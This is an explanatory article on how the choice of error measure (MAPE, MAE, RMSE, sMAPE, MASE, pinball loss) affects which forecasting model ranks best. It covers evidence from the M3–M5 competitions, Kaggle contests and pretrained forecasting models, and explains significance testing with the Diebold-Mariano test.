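*Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (Kolassa, 2020) argues that a forecaster judged by several measures needs several forecasts of the same month. Gneiting similarly asks whoever commissions a forecast to either announce the measure in advance or say which summary of the forecast distribution they want, such as the mean or the median.

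Evidence that the measures rank models similarly comes from comparisons of many methods on many series. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2021) found only small discrepancies between the rankings from different measures, especially within one category, such as percentage errors or scaled errors. Hewamalage and colleagues report that, in the same study, training on one measure and scoring by another had an insignificant effect on accuracy. They also describe an experiment in which exponential smoothing fitted to a mixture of MAPE, RMSE and MAE gave better forecasts overall, even when only one of the three was used for scoring.

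An earlier paper, *Forecasting and loss functions*, adds the practical objection that one forecast usually has many uses, so no single loss can match them all. It also found little evidence that matching the loss to the use would change how methods compare.

Estimation error may be one reason why matching the training loss to the error metric often helps so little. If the noise is symmetric, the mean and the median are equal, so the aim is to estimate that value as precisely as possible. With normal noise, forecasting with the average of five months in a leaf adds 20% to the noise variance, while using their median adds 29%. A tree trained on squared errors should then do better even if the final score is MAE. Training on absolute errors makes more sense when the data are skewed or contain outliers such as the festival month.

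Two error measures can agree closely overall and still rank a particular pair of models differently. In *QuitoBench* (2026), a forecasting benchmark with 232,200 evaluations, the rankings by MAE and by mean squared error had an average correlation of 0.85, and the same model came first on both. But on individual forecasting tasks, the Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.72. Ignoring ties, this means that about 14% of model pairs swap places when the measure changes.

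The large studies and the worked examples therefore don't contradict each other. Averaging over thousands of series mostly preserves big differences between good and bad methods. Someone with one short series is usually comparing two or three models with similar accuracy, so changing the measure can easily reverse their ranking. This is most likely if the series is skewed, has a few large peaks, or falls close to zero.

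### A reversal in the M3 comparison

The 2018 study of monthly M3 series contains several such reversals. Makridakis and colleagues scored each method by both sMAPE and MASE. These are some of the averages over all 18 months of the forecast, with each method's rank among the eight statistical methods and the best versions of the two neural networks:

| Method | sMAPE | Rank | MASE | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
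| Theta | 10.89% | 1 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 11.26% | 4= | 0.97 | 9 |
| ARIMA | 11.28% | 6 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Bayesian neural network | 12.09% | 8 | 0.93 | 6 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 12.29% | 9 | 0.96 | 8 |

ARIMA was the most accurate method by MASE but only sixth by sMAPE. Both neural networks beat simple exponential smoothing on MASE but lost to it on sMAPE. In the first six months alone, the Bayesian neural network still had a better MASE than exponential smoothing (0.64 against 0.67) and a worse sMAPE (9.39% against 9.17%), so long horizons alone don't explain the reversal.

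The rankings also differ for forecasts one month ahead, where a recurrent neural network had the second-lowest MASE of the ten machine-learning methods but the fifth-lowest sMAPE. Its MASE was lower than that of the seasonally adjusted naive forecast (0.54 against 0.56), but its sMAPE was higher (9.48% against 8.58%).

The choice of error measure also affected how the study prepared the data. Adding trend removal to the preparation that gave the perceptron its lowest sMAPE lowered its MASE from 0.56 to 0.55 but raised its sMAPE from 7.96% to 8.39%. Makridakis and colleagues considered MASE more reliable, so they removed the trend for all the machine-learning methods. For forecasts one month ahead, this widened the gap between the perceptron's sMAPE and ARIMA's from 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points.

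Both measures use absolute errors, so the difference between the mean and the median can't explain these reversals. A more likely explanation is that they weight the series differently. sMAPE compares a miss with the level of the series, while MASE compares it with the series' usual change from one year to the next. Suppose a study tests two models on two products:

| | Steady product | Erratic product | Average |
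|---|---|---|---|
| Level of sales | 1,000 | 100 | |
| Usual year-on-year change | 20 | 40 | |
| Model A's miss | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Model B's miss | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Model A's percentage error | 1% | 40% | 20.5% |
| Model B's percentage error | 2% | 30% | 16% |
| Model A's scaled error | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Model B's scaled error | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.875 |

The models have the same MAE, but model A has the lower average scaled error and model B has the lower average percentage error. The erratic product dominates the average percentage error because its errors are large relative to its level. ARIMA's better rank on MASE would fit this pattern if ARIMA did well on the steadier M3 series, but the study doesn't break down its results in a way that would confirm this.

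Another possible cause is that sMAPE penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. If sales are 100, sMAPE is 67% for a forecast of 50 and 40% for a forecast of 150. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that sMAPE may therefore favour a model that forecasts slightly too high. A method that tended to forecast too low would do relatively worse on sMAPE than on MASE.

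Egrioglu and Fildes (2020) report that sMAPE and MASE could also rank methods differently in the M4 competition, even though the correlation between them was about 0.90, so the organisers combined the two into one score.

The ranking can also depend on how a study averages errors across series. The mean is sensitive to a few series on which a model fails badly, while the median hides them. The geometric mean multiplies the errors together and takes a root, so a model that is perfect on one series and poor on all the others scores zero, the best possible result. Hewamalage and colleagues mention a suggestion to report several kinds of average side by side so that readers can spot such cases.

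### Zeros and small values

Small actual values can dominate MAPE even in a single series. Suppose the shop closes for repairs and sells 2 crates in a month when the model forecast 20. The percentage error is 900%. If the other eleven months have errors of 5%, the year's MAPE is about 80%, and almost all of it comes from an error of 18 crates that the owner probably doesn't care about. If two models are compared this way, the one with the lower forecast for that month will almost certainly have the lower MAPE.

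MAPE is undefined when actual sales are zero. In *Foundation or Formula?*, this ruled out MAPE for every simulated series with intermittent demand, because each contained a zero. Some forecasting software avoids the problem by leaving out the months with zero sales. Kolassa points out that the measured error is then the same whether the forecast for such a month was 100 or 1,000.

Leaving out zeros also changes which forecast is best. Kolassa (2023), in *How We Deal with Zero Actuals Has a Huge Impact*, warns about this effect, and we can calculate it for the simulated item that sells in 30% of months. When it does sell, the number of units is 1 plus a Poisson variable with a mean of 4. The best constant forecasts are:

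| Measure | Best monthly forecast |
|---|---|
| RMSE | 1.5 units |
| MAE | 0 units |
| MAPE without the zero months | 4 units |

MAPE usually favours low forecasts, but here it favours a forecast of 4 units a month, nearly three times the item's average sales, because the calculation excludes months with no sales. Ordering that many every month would soon leave a large surplus of unsold stock.

Kolassa and Schütz (2007), in *Advantages of the MAD/Mean ratio over the MAPE*, recommend dividing the MAE by average sales instead. In the four-month example, average sales are 187.5 crates, which gives 6.8% for model A and 6.1% for model B. A month with zero sales causes no trouble, and months with low sales no longer dominate. On a single test period, however, the ratio always ranks models as MAE does. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) notes that this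 ratio and MASE are both scaled MAEs, so forecasting the median minimises them. For an item with no sales in most months, a forecast of zero therefore still scores best.

### Choosing a measure from the decision

The most useful measure is the one that best reflects the cost of a wrong forecast. If a missing crate costs as much as an unsold one, the cost is proportional to the absolute error, and the owner should use MAE. If large misses are disproportionately expensive, for example because they require emergency deliveries, RMSE is a better choice.

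Often the costs on the two sides differ. Suppose each crate the shop runs short costs 3 in lost profit and each unsold crate costs 1. The best order is then the amount that sales stay below three times in four, because $3/(3+1) = 0.75$. The expected costs in the lognormal example are:

| Crates ordered | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| 77.9 (best for MAPE) | 130 |
| 100 (best for MAE) | 100 |
| 113.3 (best for RMSE) | 90 |
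| 140.1 (best for these costs) | 82 |

An owner who ordered the amount predicted by the forecast with the lowest MAPE would pay about 60% more than necessary. None of the three standard measures leads to the best order, so the owner needs a *quantile forecast*, which predicts the level that sales will stay below with a given probability. Its error measure, the *pinball loss*, multiplies each miss by 0.75 when sales exceed the forecast and by 0.25 when they fall short. Both ARIMA and tree ensembles can produce quantile forecasts, so a forecaster can compare them on this loss.

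Budgets call for a different choice. If the owner forecasts iced tea and lemonade separately and also wants a total, the forecasts should add up, and only forecasts of the mean do so in general. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* illustrates this with two independent products whose sales have the same skewed distribution. In units where each product averages 2, the best forecasts are:

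| Measure | Each product | Sum of the two forecasts | Best forecast of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| MAE | 1.678 | 3.356 | 3.672 |
| MAPE | 0.693 | 1.386 | 2.674 |

A company that chooses each product's model by MAPE and adds up the forecasts could badly underestimate its total sales. It should use RMSE for forecasts that have to add up.

### The case for and against MAPE

Despite these problems, businesses often use percentage errors. Gneiting collects four surveys of organisations, published from 1982 to 2007. In the earliest, 9% of respondents used absolute percentage errors and 27% used squared errors. In the other three, between 44% and 52% used absolute percentage errors and at most 10% used squared errors.

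Percentage errors are popular partly because a manager who has never seen the sales figures can understand an error of 5% and compare it across products that sell 50 and 5,000 crates. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that forecasters developed percentage measures for inventory items with high volumes and no zero months, where small denominators aren't a problem. Tofallis, in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, points out that relative accuracy is also a sensible goal if a series fluctuates more as its level rises. A miss of 12 crates may be poor for a product that sells 50 but excellent for one that sells 400.

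Tofallis nevertheless objects to MAPE because it systematically selects methods whose forecasts are too low. When sales are positive, a forecast that is too low can never have an error above 100%, but the error of a forecast that is too high has no upper limit. *Mean absolute percentage error and bias in economic forecasting* (McKenzie, 2011) sets out a theoretical model in which people judged by percentage errors also bias their forecasts downwards.

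Percentage errors also need a scale on which zero means none of the quantity. Zero crates means no sales, so the owner can use MAPE to judge sales forecasts. MAPE doesn't work for forecasts of the temperature those sales depend on, because zero degrees Celsius doesn't mean no temperature.

Tofallis suggests using the logarithm of the forecast divided by the actual value. If sales are 100, forecasts of 50 and 200 score −0.69 and 0.69, which are equal in size, whereas their percentage errors are 50% and 100%. In the lognormal example, minimising the squared logarithm gives a forecast of 100, the median, instead of 77.9. Like MAPE, this measure is undefined when sales are zero.

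MAPE is much less useful to someone with only one series, because there are no other series to compare. The owner of the drinks shop can choose between ARIMA and a random forest by MAE or RMSE, depending on the costs of forecast errors, and then divide the winner's error by average sales to report it as a percentage. If the two measures pick different models, the owner can check which months cause the disagreement. In the four-month example it would be the peak month, and the owner could decide whether a shortage then matters more than small errors during the rest of the year.

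## What forecasting competitions and later benchmarks found

Even with a suitable error measure, the owner of the drinks shop can learn little from one series with a few test months. Forecasting competitions provide much more evidence. The organisers publish many series without their latest values, then score every entrant's forecasts of those values. Entrants tune their own methods, so nobody can make a favourite model look good by tuning its rivals poorly.

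The best known are the M competitions, which the forecaster Spyros Makridakis has run since 1982. These three matter most here:

| | M3 (2000) | M4 (2018) | M5 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 3,003 | 100,000 | 42,840 |
| Frequency | Mostly monthly, quarterly and yearly | 95% monthly, quarterly and yearly | Daily |
| Horizon | 18 months, 8 quarters or 6 years | The same for these frequencies | 28 days |
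| Predictors supplied | None | None | Prices, events and food-benefit days |
| Main measure | Several, including sMAPE | sMAPE and MASE combined | Weighted RMSSE |
| Most accurate | Theta method | Neural network combined with exponential smoothing | Average of boosted-tree models |

### M3 and the case for simple methods

The early competitions favoured simple methods, but not ARIMA in particular. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) recount in *The M5 Accuracy competition* that in 1982 a simple exponential smoothing method beat the Box-Jenkins approach to ARIMA. In M3, simple methods again beat more complex ones. The Theta method was the most accurate on average, and combinations of methods beat the individual methods they combined.

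M3 closely matches the situation of someone with one short series, because most of its series are short and low-frequency. The 2018 study of its monthly series, described earlier, extended the result to neural networks and single regression trees. Neither provides evidence about models with predictors, because the M3 data contain only the series themselves.

### M4 and its two hybrid winners

*The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) covers 61 forecasting methods. The competition's data included 48,000 monthly, 24,000 quarterly and 23,000 yearly series. The organisers divided each method's sMAPE and MASE by those of a seasonally adjusted naive forecast, then averaged the two ratios. One benchmark was the unweighted average of three exponential smoothing methods: one without a trend, one with a trend and one with a damped trend.

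*The M4 Competition* (2018), the organisers' initial report, found that none of the six pure machine-learning entries beat the average of the three exponential smoothing methods, and only one beat the seasonally adjusted naive forecast. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations of mostly statistical approaches.

Six entries can't represent every way of using machine learning. On the yearly M4 series, for example, Martínez and Frías later transformed the data and got slightly lower errors from a random forest than from ARIMA. Still, the six entries' results are a reason not to apply a general-purpose method to short series without adapting it.

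The two most accurate entries did use machine learning, but each relied on statistical methods for part of the forecast. The winner, by Slawek Smyl, used exponential smoothing to estimate each series' level and seasonal pattern, and a neural network to forecast what remained. Roughly,

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = \text{level}_T \times \text{seasonal factor}_{T+h} \times \text{network output}_h$$

If a drinks shop's level is 200 crates, January's seasonal factor is 0.95 and the network's output is 1.01, the forecast is 200 × 0.95 × 1.01 = 191.9 crates. The network doesn't have to learn the shop's size or seasonal pattern, so it can be used for many series. This method's average sMAPE was almost 10% lower than that of the average of exponential smoothing forecasts.

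The runner-up combined seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method. Boosted trees set the weights, using features of each series such as its length and the strength of its trend. If ARIMA forecasts 190 crates, exponential smoothing 186 and the naive method 196, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the combined forecast is 190. Trees can't forecast values above those in their training data, but this doesn't matter here because the ARIMA and exponential smoothing forecasts already follow the trend.

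It isn't clear how much the machine learning added. Makridakis and colleagues note that both entries were about as accurate as the median of four statistical forecasts. Such a median takes a few lines of code to compute and needs no data from other series.

### Why one model for many short series can win

Both hybrids learned from many series at once, which avoids much of the error of estimating coefficients from a small sample. An autoregression with twelve lags and a constant has 13 coefficients, and estimating them from the shop's 48 complete rows adds about 13/48, or 27%, to the expected squared error. If 100 similar shops share the same coefficients, pooling them gives 4,800 rows, and estimation adds only 0.3%.

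The disadvantage is that shops differ. Suppose sales in each shop, measured from their average, equal $\phi$ times the previous month's value plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The value of $\phi$ averages 0.7 across shops and has a standard deviation of $s$. Estimating one shop's own $\phi$ from $n$ months adds roughly $\sigma^2/n$ to its squared error. Using the average of 0.7 for every shop adds $s^2$ times the variance of sales, which is $s^2\sigma^2/(1-0.7^2)$. The shared coefficient is therefore better on average if

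$$s < \sqrt{\frac{1-0.7^2}{n}}$$

The limit is 0.092 with 60 months of data and 0.029 with 600, so if $s$ is 0.05, pooling helps shops with 60 months of data and harms shops with 600.

Pooling can work even when the series are quite different. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2021), in *Principles and algorithms for forecasting groups of time series*, showed that a sufficiently complex pooled model can produce the same forecasts as a separate model for each series. For example, suppose one shop grows by 2% a month and another shrinks by 3%. A single equation forecasts both exactly:

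$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = 1.99\,y_t - 0.9894\,y_{t-1}$$

If the growing shop sold 100 and then 102 crates, the forecast is 104.04. If the shrinking shop sold 100 and then 97, the forecast is 94.09. Two lags are enough to tell these shops apart, but real sales are noisy, so a pooled model usually needs more.

Pooled models can include the extra lags because all the series share one set of coefficients. A hundred separate airline models have 200 coefficients, while one pooled autoregression with 36 lags and a constant has 37, however many shops there are. Montero-Manso and Hyndman found that pooled linear models were competitive with separate models while using far fewer parameters. Pooling isn't specific to machine learning, so when a pooled random forest beats separate ARIMA models, the pooling may explain the result better than the trees do.

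The owner of one shop could pool the sales of its drinks. Twenty drinks would give twenty times as many rows but less than twenty times as much information, because a hot summer raises sales of most of them at once.

### M5: 42,840 series of Walmart sales

M5 was much better suited to pooling series and using predictors. Its data cover daily sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores in three US states, from January 2011 to June 2016. There are 30,490 series for individual products in individual stores, and totals for departments, stores, states and all ten stores together bring the number to 42,840 series at twelve levels. Entrants forecast sales 28 days ahead. Besides past sales, they had prices, a calendar of events and holidays, and the days on which each state's stores accepted food benefits.

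The organisers used squared errors because many products sell nothing on most days, and absolute errors would have rewarded forecasts close to zero. They scaled these errors to compute the RMSSE, gave more weight to series with higher dollar sales, and weighted the twelve levels equally.

This weighting strongly affects the headline results. The nine highest levels contain only 154 series but make up three quarters of the score, while the 30,490 product-store series make up one twelfth. A method could therefore score very well by forecasting the totals accurately, even if it improved forecasts for individual products only slightly.

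The winner was YeonJun Im, a South Korean undergraduate with little forecasting experience. Im trained 220 LightGBM models on groups of series, such as all the products in one store or one department of a store. The forecast for each series was the average of six of these models, three recursive and three direct. In Im's tests on past data, the recursive models were more accurate on average but less stable, so Im averaged the two kinds as a compromise.

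Some of the other leading teams corrected for the trees' difficulty with trends. The runner-up scaled its LightGBM forecasts to match a neural network's forecasts of the larger totals. The fifth-placed team scaled its forecasts so that each department's average sales in a store matched the average over the previous 28 days.

The M5 winner scored 0.520, 22% better than the organisers' best benchmark, exponential smoothing, which scored 0.671. But only 415 of the 5,507 teams (7.5%) beat that benchmark, and fewer than half beat the naive forecast. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, concludes that beating exponential smoothing takes more work than assembling a standard machine-learning pipeline, though he allows that some teams may have lost interest after their first attempt.

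### ARIMA and the random forest in M5

The organisers also ran 24 benchmarks of their own, including ARIMA and a random forest. In the table, *top-down* methods forecast total sales and divide the forecast among products in proportion to recent sales. *Bottom-up* methods forecast every product in every store and add up the results. Lower scores are better:

| Method | All levels | Total sales | One product in one store |
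|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.520 | 0.199 | 0.884 |
| Exponential smoothing, bottom-up | 0.671 | 0.426 | 0.915 |
| ARIMA with predictors, top-down | 0.691 | 0.374 | 0.912 |
| ARIMA, top-down | 0.796 | 0.615 | 0.910 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.847 | 0.560 | 1.176 |
| ARIMA, bottom-up | 0.908 | 0.829 | 0.917 |
| Random forest, bottom-up | 1.010 | 0.960 | 0.940 |
| Pooled random forest, bottom-up | 1.065 | 1.062 | 0.932 |

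The random forest's score is 46% higher than that of ARIMA with predictors, but this is not clean evidence that ARIMA beats random forests. The ARIMA model had two predictors, the number of states accepting food benefits that day and whether there was a special event. The forest used only the last 14 days of sales and forecast the 28 days recursively.

The aggregation scheme also differs. Total sales have a clear weekly pattern that ARIMA can estimate, but noise hides much of it in the sales of one product in one store. Forecasting the total first lowers ARIMA's score from 0.908 to 0.796. The organisers didn't test a top-down random forest.

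Bottom-up ARIMA is a fairer match for the forest, because both learned from one product-store series at a time and neither had predictors. The forest's score is 11% higher across all levels, but only 2.5% higher for individual products. ARIMA still wins, but by a much smaller margin than in the headline scores. The comparison is still imperfect, because the software chose ARIMA's orders separately for each series, while every forest had the same settings.

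For individual products, all the serious methods have similar scores. The winner's score there is 3% lower than those of exponential smoothing and ARIMA with predictors, and 6% lower than the forest's. The runner-up scored 0.907, the same as a plain average of exponential smoothing and ARIMA.

The pooled random forest was slightly better than separate forests on individual products but worse on the totals, so pooling doesn't guarantee an improvement. One likely reason is bias. Suppose a model forecasts each of 10,000 products 0.1 units too low, and each forecast also has an error of about 2 units that is unrelated to the errors for other products. The bias hardly matters for one product. In the total, the unrelated errors partly cancel and leave an error of about 200 units, but the biases add up to 1,000.

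The two predictors cut ARIMA's error by 39% on total sales but did not reduce it on individual products. This is partly because the top-down method splits the total in fixed proportions, so it can't account for food-benefit days raising sales of bread more than sales of toys.

### How far M5 applies to other sales data

Kolassa argues that Walmart isn't a typical retailer. It follows an "everyday low prices" strategy with few promotions, which makes its sales easier to forecast with exponential smoothing. Most retailers rely on promotions that differ in price, advertising and conditions, and he expects more complex models with promotion data to have a clearer advantage there. The M5 results may therefore understate how much predictors can improve boosted trees' forecasts at other retailers.

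M5 probably overstates their advantage in other ways. Kolassa reports that the winner had a lower squared error than exponential smoothing on only 58.5% of series. Exponential smoothing beat all five leading entries on 19.3% of series.

Kolassa also doubts that small gains for individual products change what shops order. If a shop sells 3 units a week, a forecast of 4 is more accurate than a forecast of 6. But if the shop has none in stock and the supplier sells only packs of 8, the shop will order one pack either way. At a European retailer he worked with, only 168 of 929 products came in single units, and the most common pack size was 12.

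Each Walmart series in M5 has up to 1,941 days of sales before the test period, enough for about 277 repeats of the weekly pattern, while the drinks shop's 60 months contain only five repeats of the yearly one. The winning trees could also learn from tens of millions of rows, and the shop has 48. M5 is good evidence for pooled boosted trees when a business has thousands of related daily series, but it provides little evidence about a random forest fitted to one monthly series.

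### Six Kaggle competitions

M5 took place on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. Bojer and Meldgaard (2020), in *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, reviewed six earlier contests there and compared each winner with the better of two naive forecasts:

| Competition | Observations per series | Number of series | Winning method | Winner's error relative to naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
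| Walmart store sales (2014) | 143 weeks | 3,331 | Mainly exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 0.73 |
| Walmart in stormy weather (2015) | 851–1,011 days | 255 | Smoothing plus penalised regression | 0.70 |
| Rossmann pharmacies (2015) | 942 days | 1,115 | Boosted trees | 0.26 |
| Wikipedia page views (2017) | 970 days | About 145,000 | Neural networks | 0.73 |
| Favorita groceries (2018) | 1,684 days | About 210,000 | Boosted trees and neural networks | 0.40 |
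| Restaurant visits (2018) | 478 days | 821 | Boosted trees and neural networks | 0.73 |

Classical time-series methods won only the 2014 Walmart contest, which was also the only one with fewer than 150 observations per series. For each department, the winner put all the stores' sales in a table and kept only the main patterns they shared, which removed much of each store's own noise. The winner then forecast each cleaned series separately with exponential smoothing and ARIMA. A chain with ten branches could pool its data in the same way and still use linear models.

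Careful handling of the calendar mattered more in that contest than the choice of model. The top eight entrants all shifted the data so that holidays fell in the same week every year. The third-placed entry took a weighted average of the two closest weeks from the previous year and adjusted it for growth and warm days. Its error was only 4% higher than the winner's. For monthly sales, the equivalent is to adjust for whether Easter falls in March or April.

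Penalised regression won the stormy-weather contest. The winner estimated each product's normal sales with a smooth curve, then predicted departures from it with one lasso-type regression for all the products. ARIMA alone had an error 17% higher than the winner's. However, contestants were filling gaps in the record using sales data from before and after each gap, which is easier than forecasting.

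Boosted trees and neural networks won the other four competitions. Bojer and Meldgaard attribute this to the data, which contained many zeros and useful outside information such as promotions, holidays and restaurant reservations. The Rossmann winner adjusted the trees' forecasts with a ridge regression to capture the trend. The winner beat the best simpler entry, which placed 26th, by 11%. That entry forecast each shop with ARIMA and exponential smoothing, then corrected the errors with boosted trees.

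More traditional models came close to the winners when outside information was less useful or the dataset was smaller. In the Wikipedia page-view contest, an entry that used statistical filters and moving medians came eighth, about 6% behind the winner. In the restaurant contest, an entry that used a similar filter came 33rd but was only 2.4% behind.

Predictors that would normally need their own forecasts, such as the weather and economic indicators, helped little in any of these contests, even though contestants often had the actual future values. Promotions and holidays, which a business knows in advance, helped much more.

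This review is limited because many entrants never described their methods. The first widely used boosting software also appeared only around the time of the first two contests, so trees might do better on those data today. All six contests used daily or weekly series, which Bojer and Meldgaard found generally had weaker trends and less persistence than the M4 series, and ARIMA models exploit strong persistence.

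In the next M competition, M6, which ran from 2022 to 2023, entrants forecast the relative returns of 100 financial assets. Returns are close to unpredictable, so the results are little help in forecasting sales.

### Pretrained models as ready-made pooling

A pretrained forecasting model gives someone with one series many of the benefits of pooling. A company trains a large neural network on a huge collection of series and publishes it. The owner of the drinks shop can then enter 60 monthly values and get forecasts without estimating any coefficients. The best-known models include Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai.

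Two public benchmarks compare pretrained forecasting models with older methods. GIFT-Eval (2024) has 23 datasets with more than 144,000 series, and fev-bench (2025) has 100 forecasting tasks, 46 of them with predictors. In the original results of both, the best of these models were more accurate on average than automatically fitted ARIMA.

Those averages are not a direct guide for monthly, quarterly or yearly data. Much of GIFT-Eval consists of series recorded daily or more often, with long histories and several overlapping seasonal patterns, which are difficult for ARIMA. Its low-frequency data come largely from M4, and Google trained the first version of TimesFM partly on M4 series. A pretrained model may therefore have been trained on some of the test data, unlike ARIMA. Comparing the models on unpublished sales records avoids this problem.

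Susnjak and Ranathunga (2026), in *Forecasting Commencing Enrolments Under Data Sparsity*, forecast the number of new students at a university one year ahead, separately for domestic and international students. Each series had 19 yearly values, from 2007 to 2025. They repeated the forecast from successive years and compared ten versions of Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM with ARIMA and the naive forecast. They did not test any tree ensembles.

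The study also tested two predictors. For domestic students, this was an index of how much pressure the university was under, which language models had scored from written evidence about each year. For international students, it was how often people searched for the university's name on Google. Both predictors used only past values. The table shows the MAE, in students, for some of the models:

| Model | Domestic, no predictor | Domestic, with pressure index |
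|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt-Tiny | 358 | 321 |
| Naive forecast | 372 | 372 |
| Chronos-2 | 386 | 388 |
| TimesFM-500 | 396 | 510 |
| ARIMA | 509 | 698 |

| Model | International, no predictor | International, with Google searches |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Small | 169 | 182 |
| Moirai-Base | 184 | 181 |
| Chronos-2 | 201 | 212 |
| Naive forecast | 210 | 210 |
| TimesFM-500 | 226 | 239 |

ARIMA ranked tenth of the twelve methods for domestic students and ninth for international students. With predictors added, it came last for both groups, and its error for international students was 364, 74% above the naive forecast's.

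The small sample probably explains much of this. By the formula for random predictors, estimating five coefficients from 15 yearly values adds about 56% to the expected squared error. The naive forecast is an ARIMA model with one difference and no coefficients, so ARIMA's larger error must come from added terms or an omitted difference.

The pretrained models' advantage over the naive forecast is less certain. Without a predictor, the best of the ten versions had an MAE only 3.6% lower than the naive forecast's for domestic students, and its RMSE was almost the same (455 against 457). The other nine all had a higher MAE than the naive forecast. Picking the best version after seeing the results also makes its advantage look larger than it would be in future years. For international students the best version's MAE was 19% lower, but Susnjak and Ranathunga warn that short yearly records make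 it hard to detect small, systematic differences.

The predictors didn't help pretrained models reliably either. The pressure index lowered the MAE of all four Chronos-Bolt versions, left Chronos-2's almost unchanged and raised that of TimesFM-500 by 29%. TimesFM uses predictors by fitting a small linear regression to its own errors, so it relies on the same few years of data as ARIMA. The index may also contain some hindsight, because the language models scored past years from evidence dated to each year but were trained long afterwards on text that describes what happened next.

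## How to test whether one model has beaten another

In the university study, the best pretrained model beat the naive forecast of domestic enrolments by 3.6%, but the test covered only a few years. The drinks shop's owner may well find a similar gap between ARIMA and a random forest, and then has to judge whether it would last or was due to chance in the test months.

### Twelve months of differences

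Suppose the owner refits both models every month and forecasts each month of 2025 one month ahead. ARIMA's MAE is 8.0 crates and the forest's is 8.8. This is the forest's absolute error minus ARIMA's in each month:

| Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | −3.3 | 0.8 | 4.9 | −0.5 | −2.2 | 5.3 | 3.8 | −3.7 | 0.8 | −1.7 | 3.3 |

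ARIMA was closer in seven months and the forest in five. The differences average 0.8 crates, but their standard deviation is 3.

The usual way to judge such a gap is the *Diebold-Mariano test*, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. Let $d_t$ be the difference between the two models' losses in month $t$, $\bar{d}$ the average over $T$ months, and $\hat\omega$ an estimate of how much the differences vary. The test statistic is

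$$\text{DM} = \sqrt{T}\;\frac{\bar{d}}{\hat\omega}$$

For forecasts one month ahead, $\hat\omega$ is the standard deviation of the differences, so the statistic is $\sqrt{12} \times 0.8/3 = 0.92$. If the models were equally accurate and the test were long, the statistic would fall outside ±1.96 5% of the time. The owner can use squared errors or any other loss, but should choose it before seeing the results.

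With only twelve months, the normal distribution makes false alarms too likely. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed two changes in 1997, which Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, set out. One rescales the statistic, with $h$ as the forecast horizon:

$$\text{corrected DM} = \sqrt{\frac{T + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/T}{T}} \times \text{DM}$$

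The other replaces the normal distribution with Student's $t$ distribution with $T-1$ degrees of freedom, which raises the threshold in small samples. For the shop, the scaling factor is $\sqrt{11/12} = 0.957$, so the corrected statistic is 0.88, and the threshold is 2.20. Two equally accurate models would produce a gap at least this large in about 40% of such tests. At a horizon of one month, the corrected test is the same as a paired $t$-test on the monthly differences.

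### How long the test would have to be

If the average difference and the standard deviation stayed the same, the statistic would reach 2 when $\sqrt{T} \times 0.8/3 = 2$, which takes about 57 months. Testing on that many months would use almost the shop's entire record and leave almost nothing for training. Even then, if the true difference is 0.8, the owner would have only about an even chance of a significant result, because the average in any one test is as likely to fall below 0.8 as above it. An 80% chance would require about 110 months.

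With a shorter test, only a very large average difference can be significant. Over 12 months it would have to be 2.0 crates, a quarter of ARIMA's MAE. Over six months it would have to be 3.4 crates, or 43% of ARIMA's MAE.

Harvey and colleagues measured how often the corrected test finds a real difference at the 10% significance level. With eight one-step forecasts, it did so in 71% of simulations when one model's expected squared error was twelve times the other's. With 64 forecasts, it succeeded about as often when one model's expected squared error was twice the other's.

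Their simulated models made unrelated errors. Real models usually make similar errors, because an unexpected heatwave surprises all of them, and this makes a gap easier to detect. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, calculated how much larger one model's error variance has to be for significance at the 5% level. Taking square roots gives the gap in RMSE, here for forecasts with no bias and no correlation over time:

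| Test observations | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 66% | 30% |
| 20 | 47% | 40% | 19% |
| 40 | 30% | 26% | 13% |
| 80 | 20% | 17% | 9% |
| 160 | 14% | 12% | 6% |

Ashley concluded that test periods much shorter than 40 observations are unlikely to be adequate. Many published gaps between ARIMA and machine-learning models are below 10%, so a single monthly series can rarely confirm them.

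In a short test, one extreme error can also make a difference between models look significant. Ashley describes two models of the US wheat market that forecast domestic consumption over 16 quarters. One had a 19% lower mean squared error, and the gap seemed significant at between the 0.3% and 3% levels. But both models had made very large errors in the same quarter. Without that quarter, the reduction was 15% and the typical significance level rose to 8%. The drinks shop's festival month could have the same effect.

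### Testing forecasts several months ahead

The owner really wants forecasts up to three months ahead, and those are harder to test. A forecast made in January for April and one made in February for May both miss whatever surprise happens in March. The loss differences of neighbouring months are therefore related, and the variance estimate has to include their autocovariances $\hat\gamma_j$ up to lag $h-1$:

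$$\hat\omega^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j$$

On a short test this estimate can be negative, which leaves no standard deviation to divide by. If the twelve differences in the table came from forecasts three months ahead, $\hat\gamma_0$ would be 9, $\hat\gamma_1$ would be −2.2 and $\hat\gamma_2$ would be −4.4, so $\hat\omega^2$ would be −4.2. Harvey and colleagues ran simulations without serial correlation, and in tests with eight forecasts the estimate was negative about 18% of the time at three steps ahead and 42% of the time at six steps ahead.

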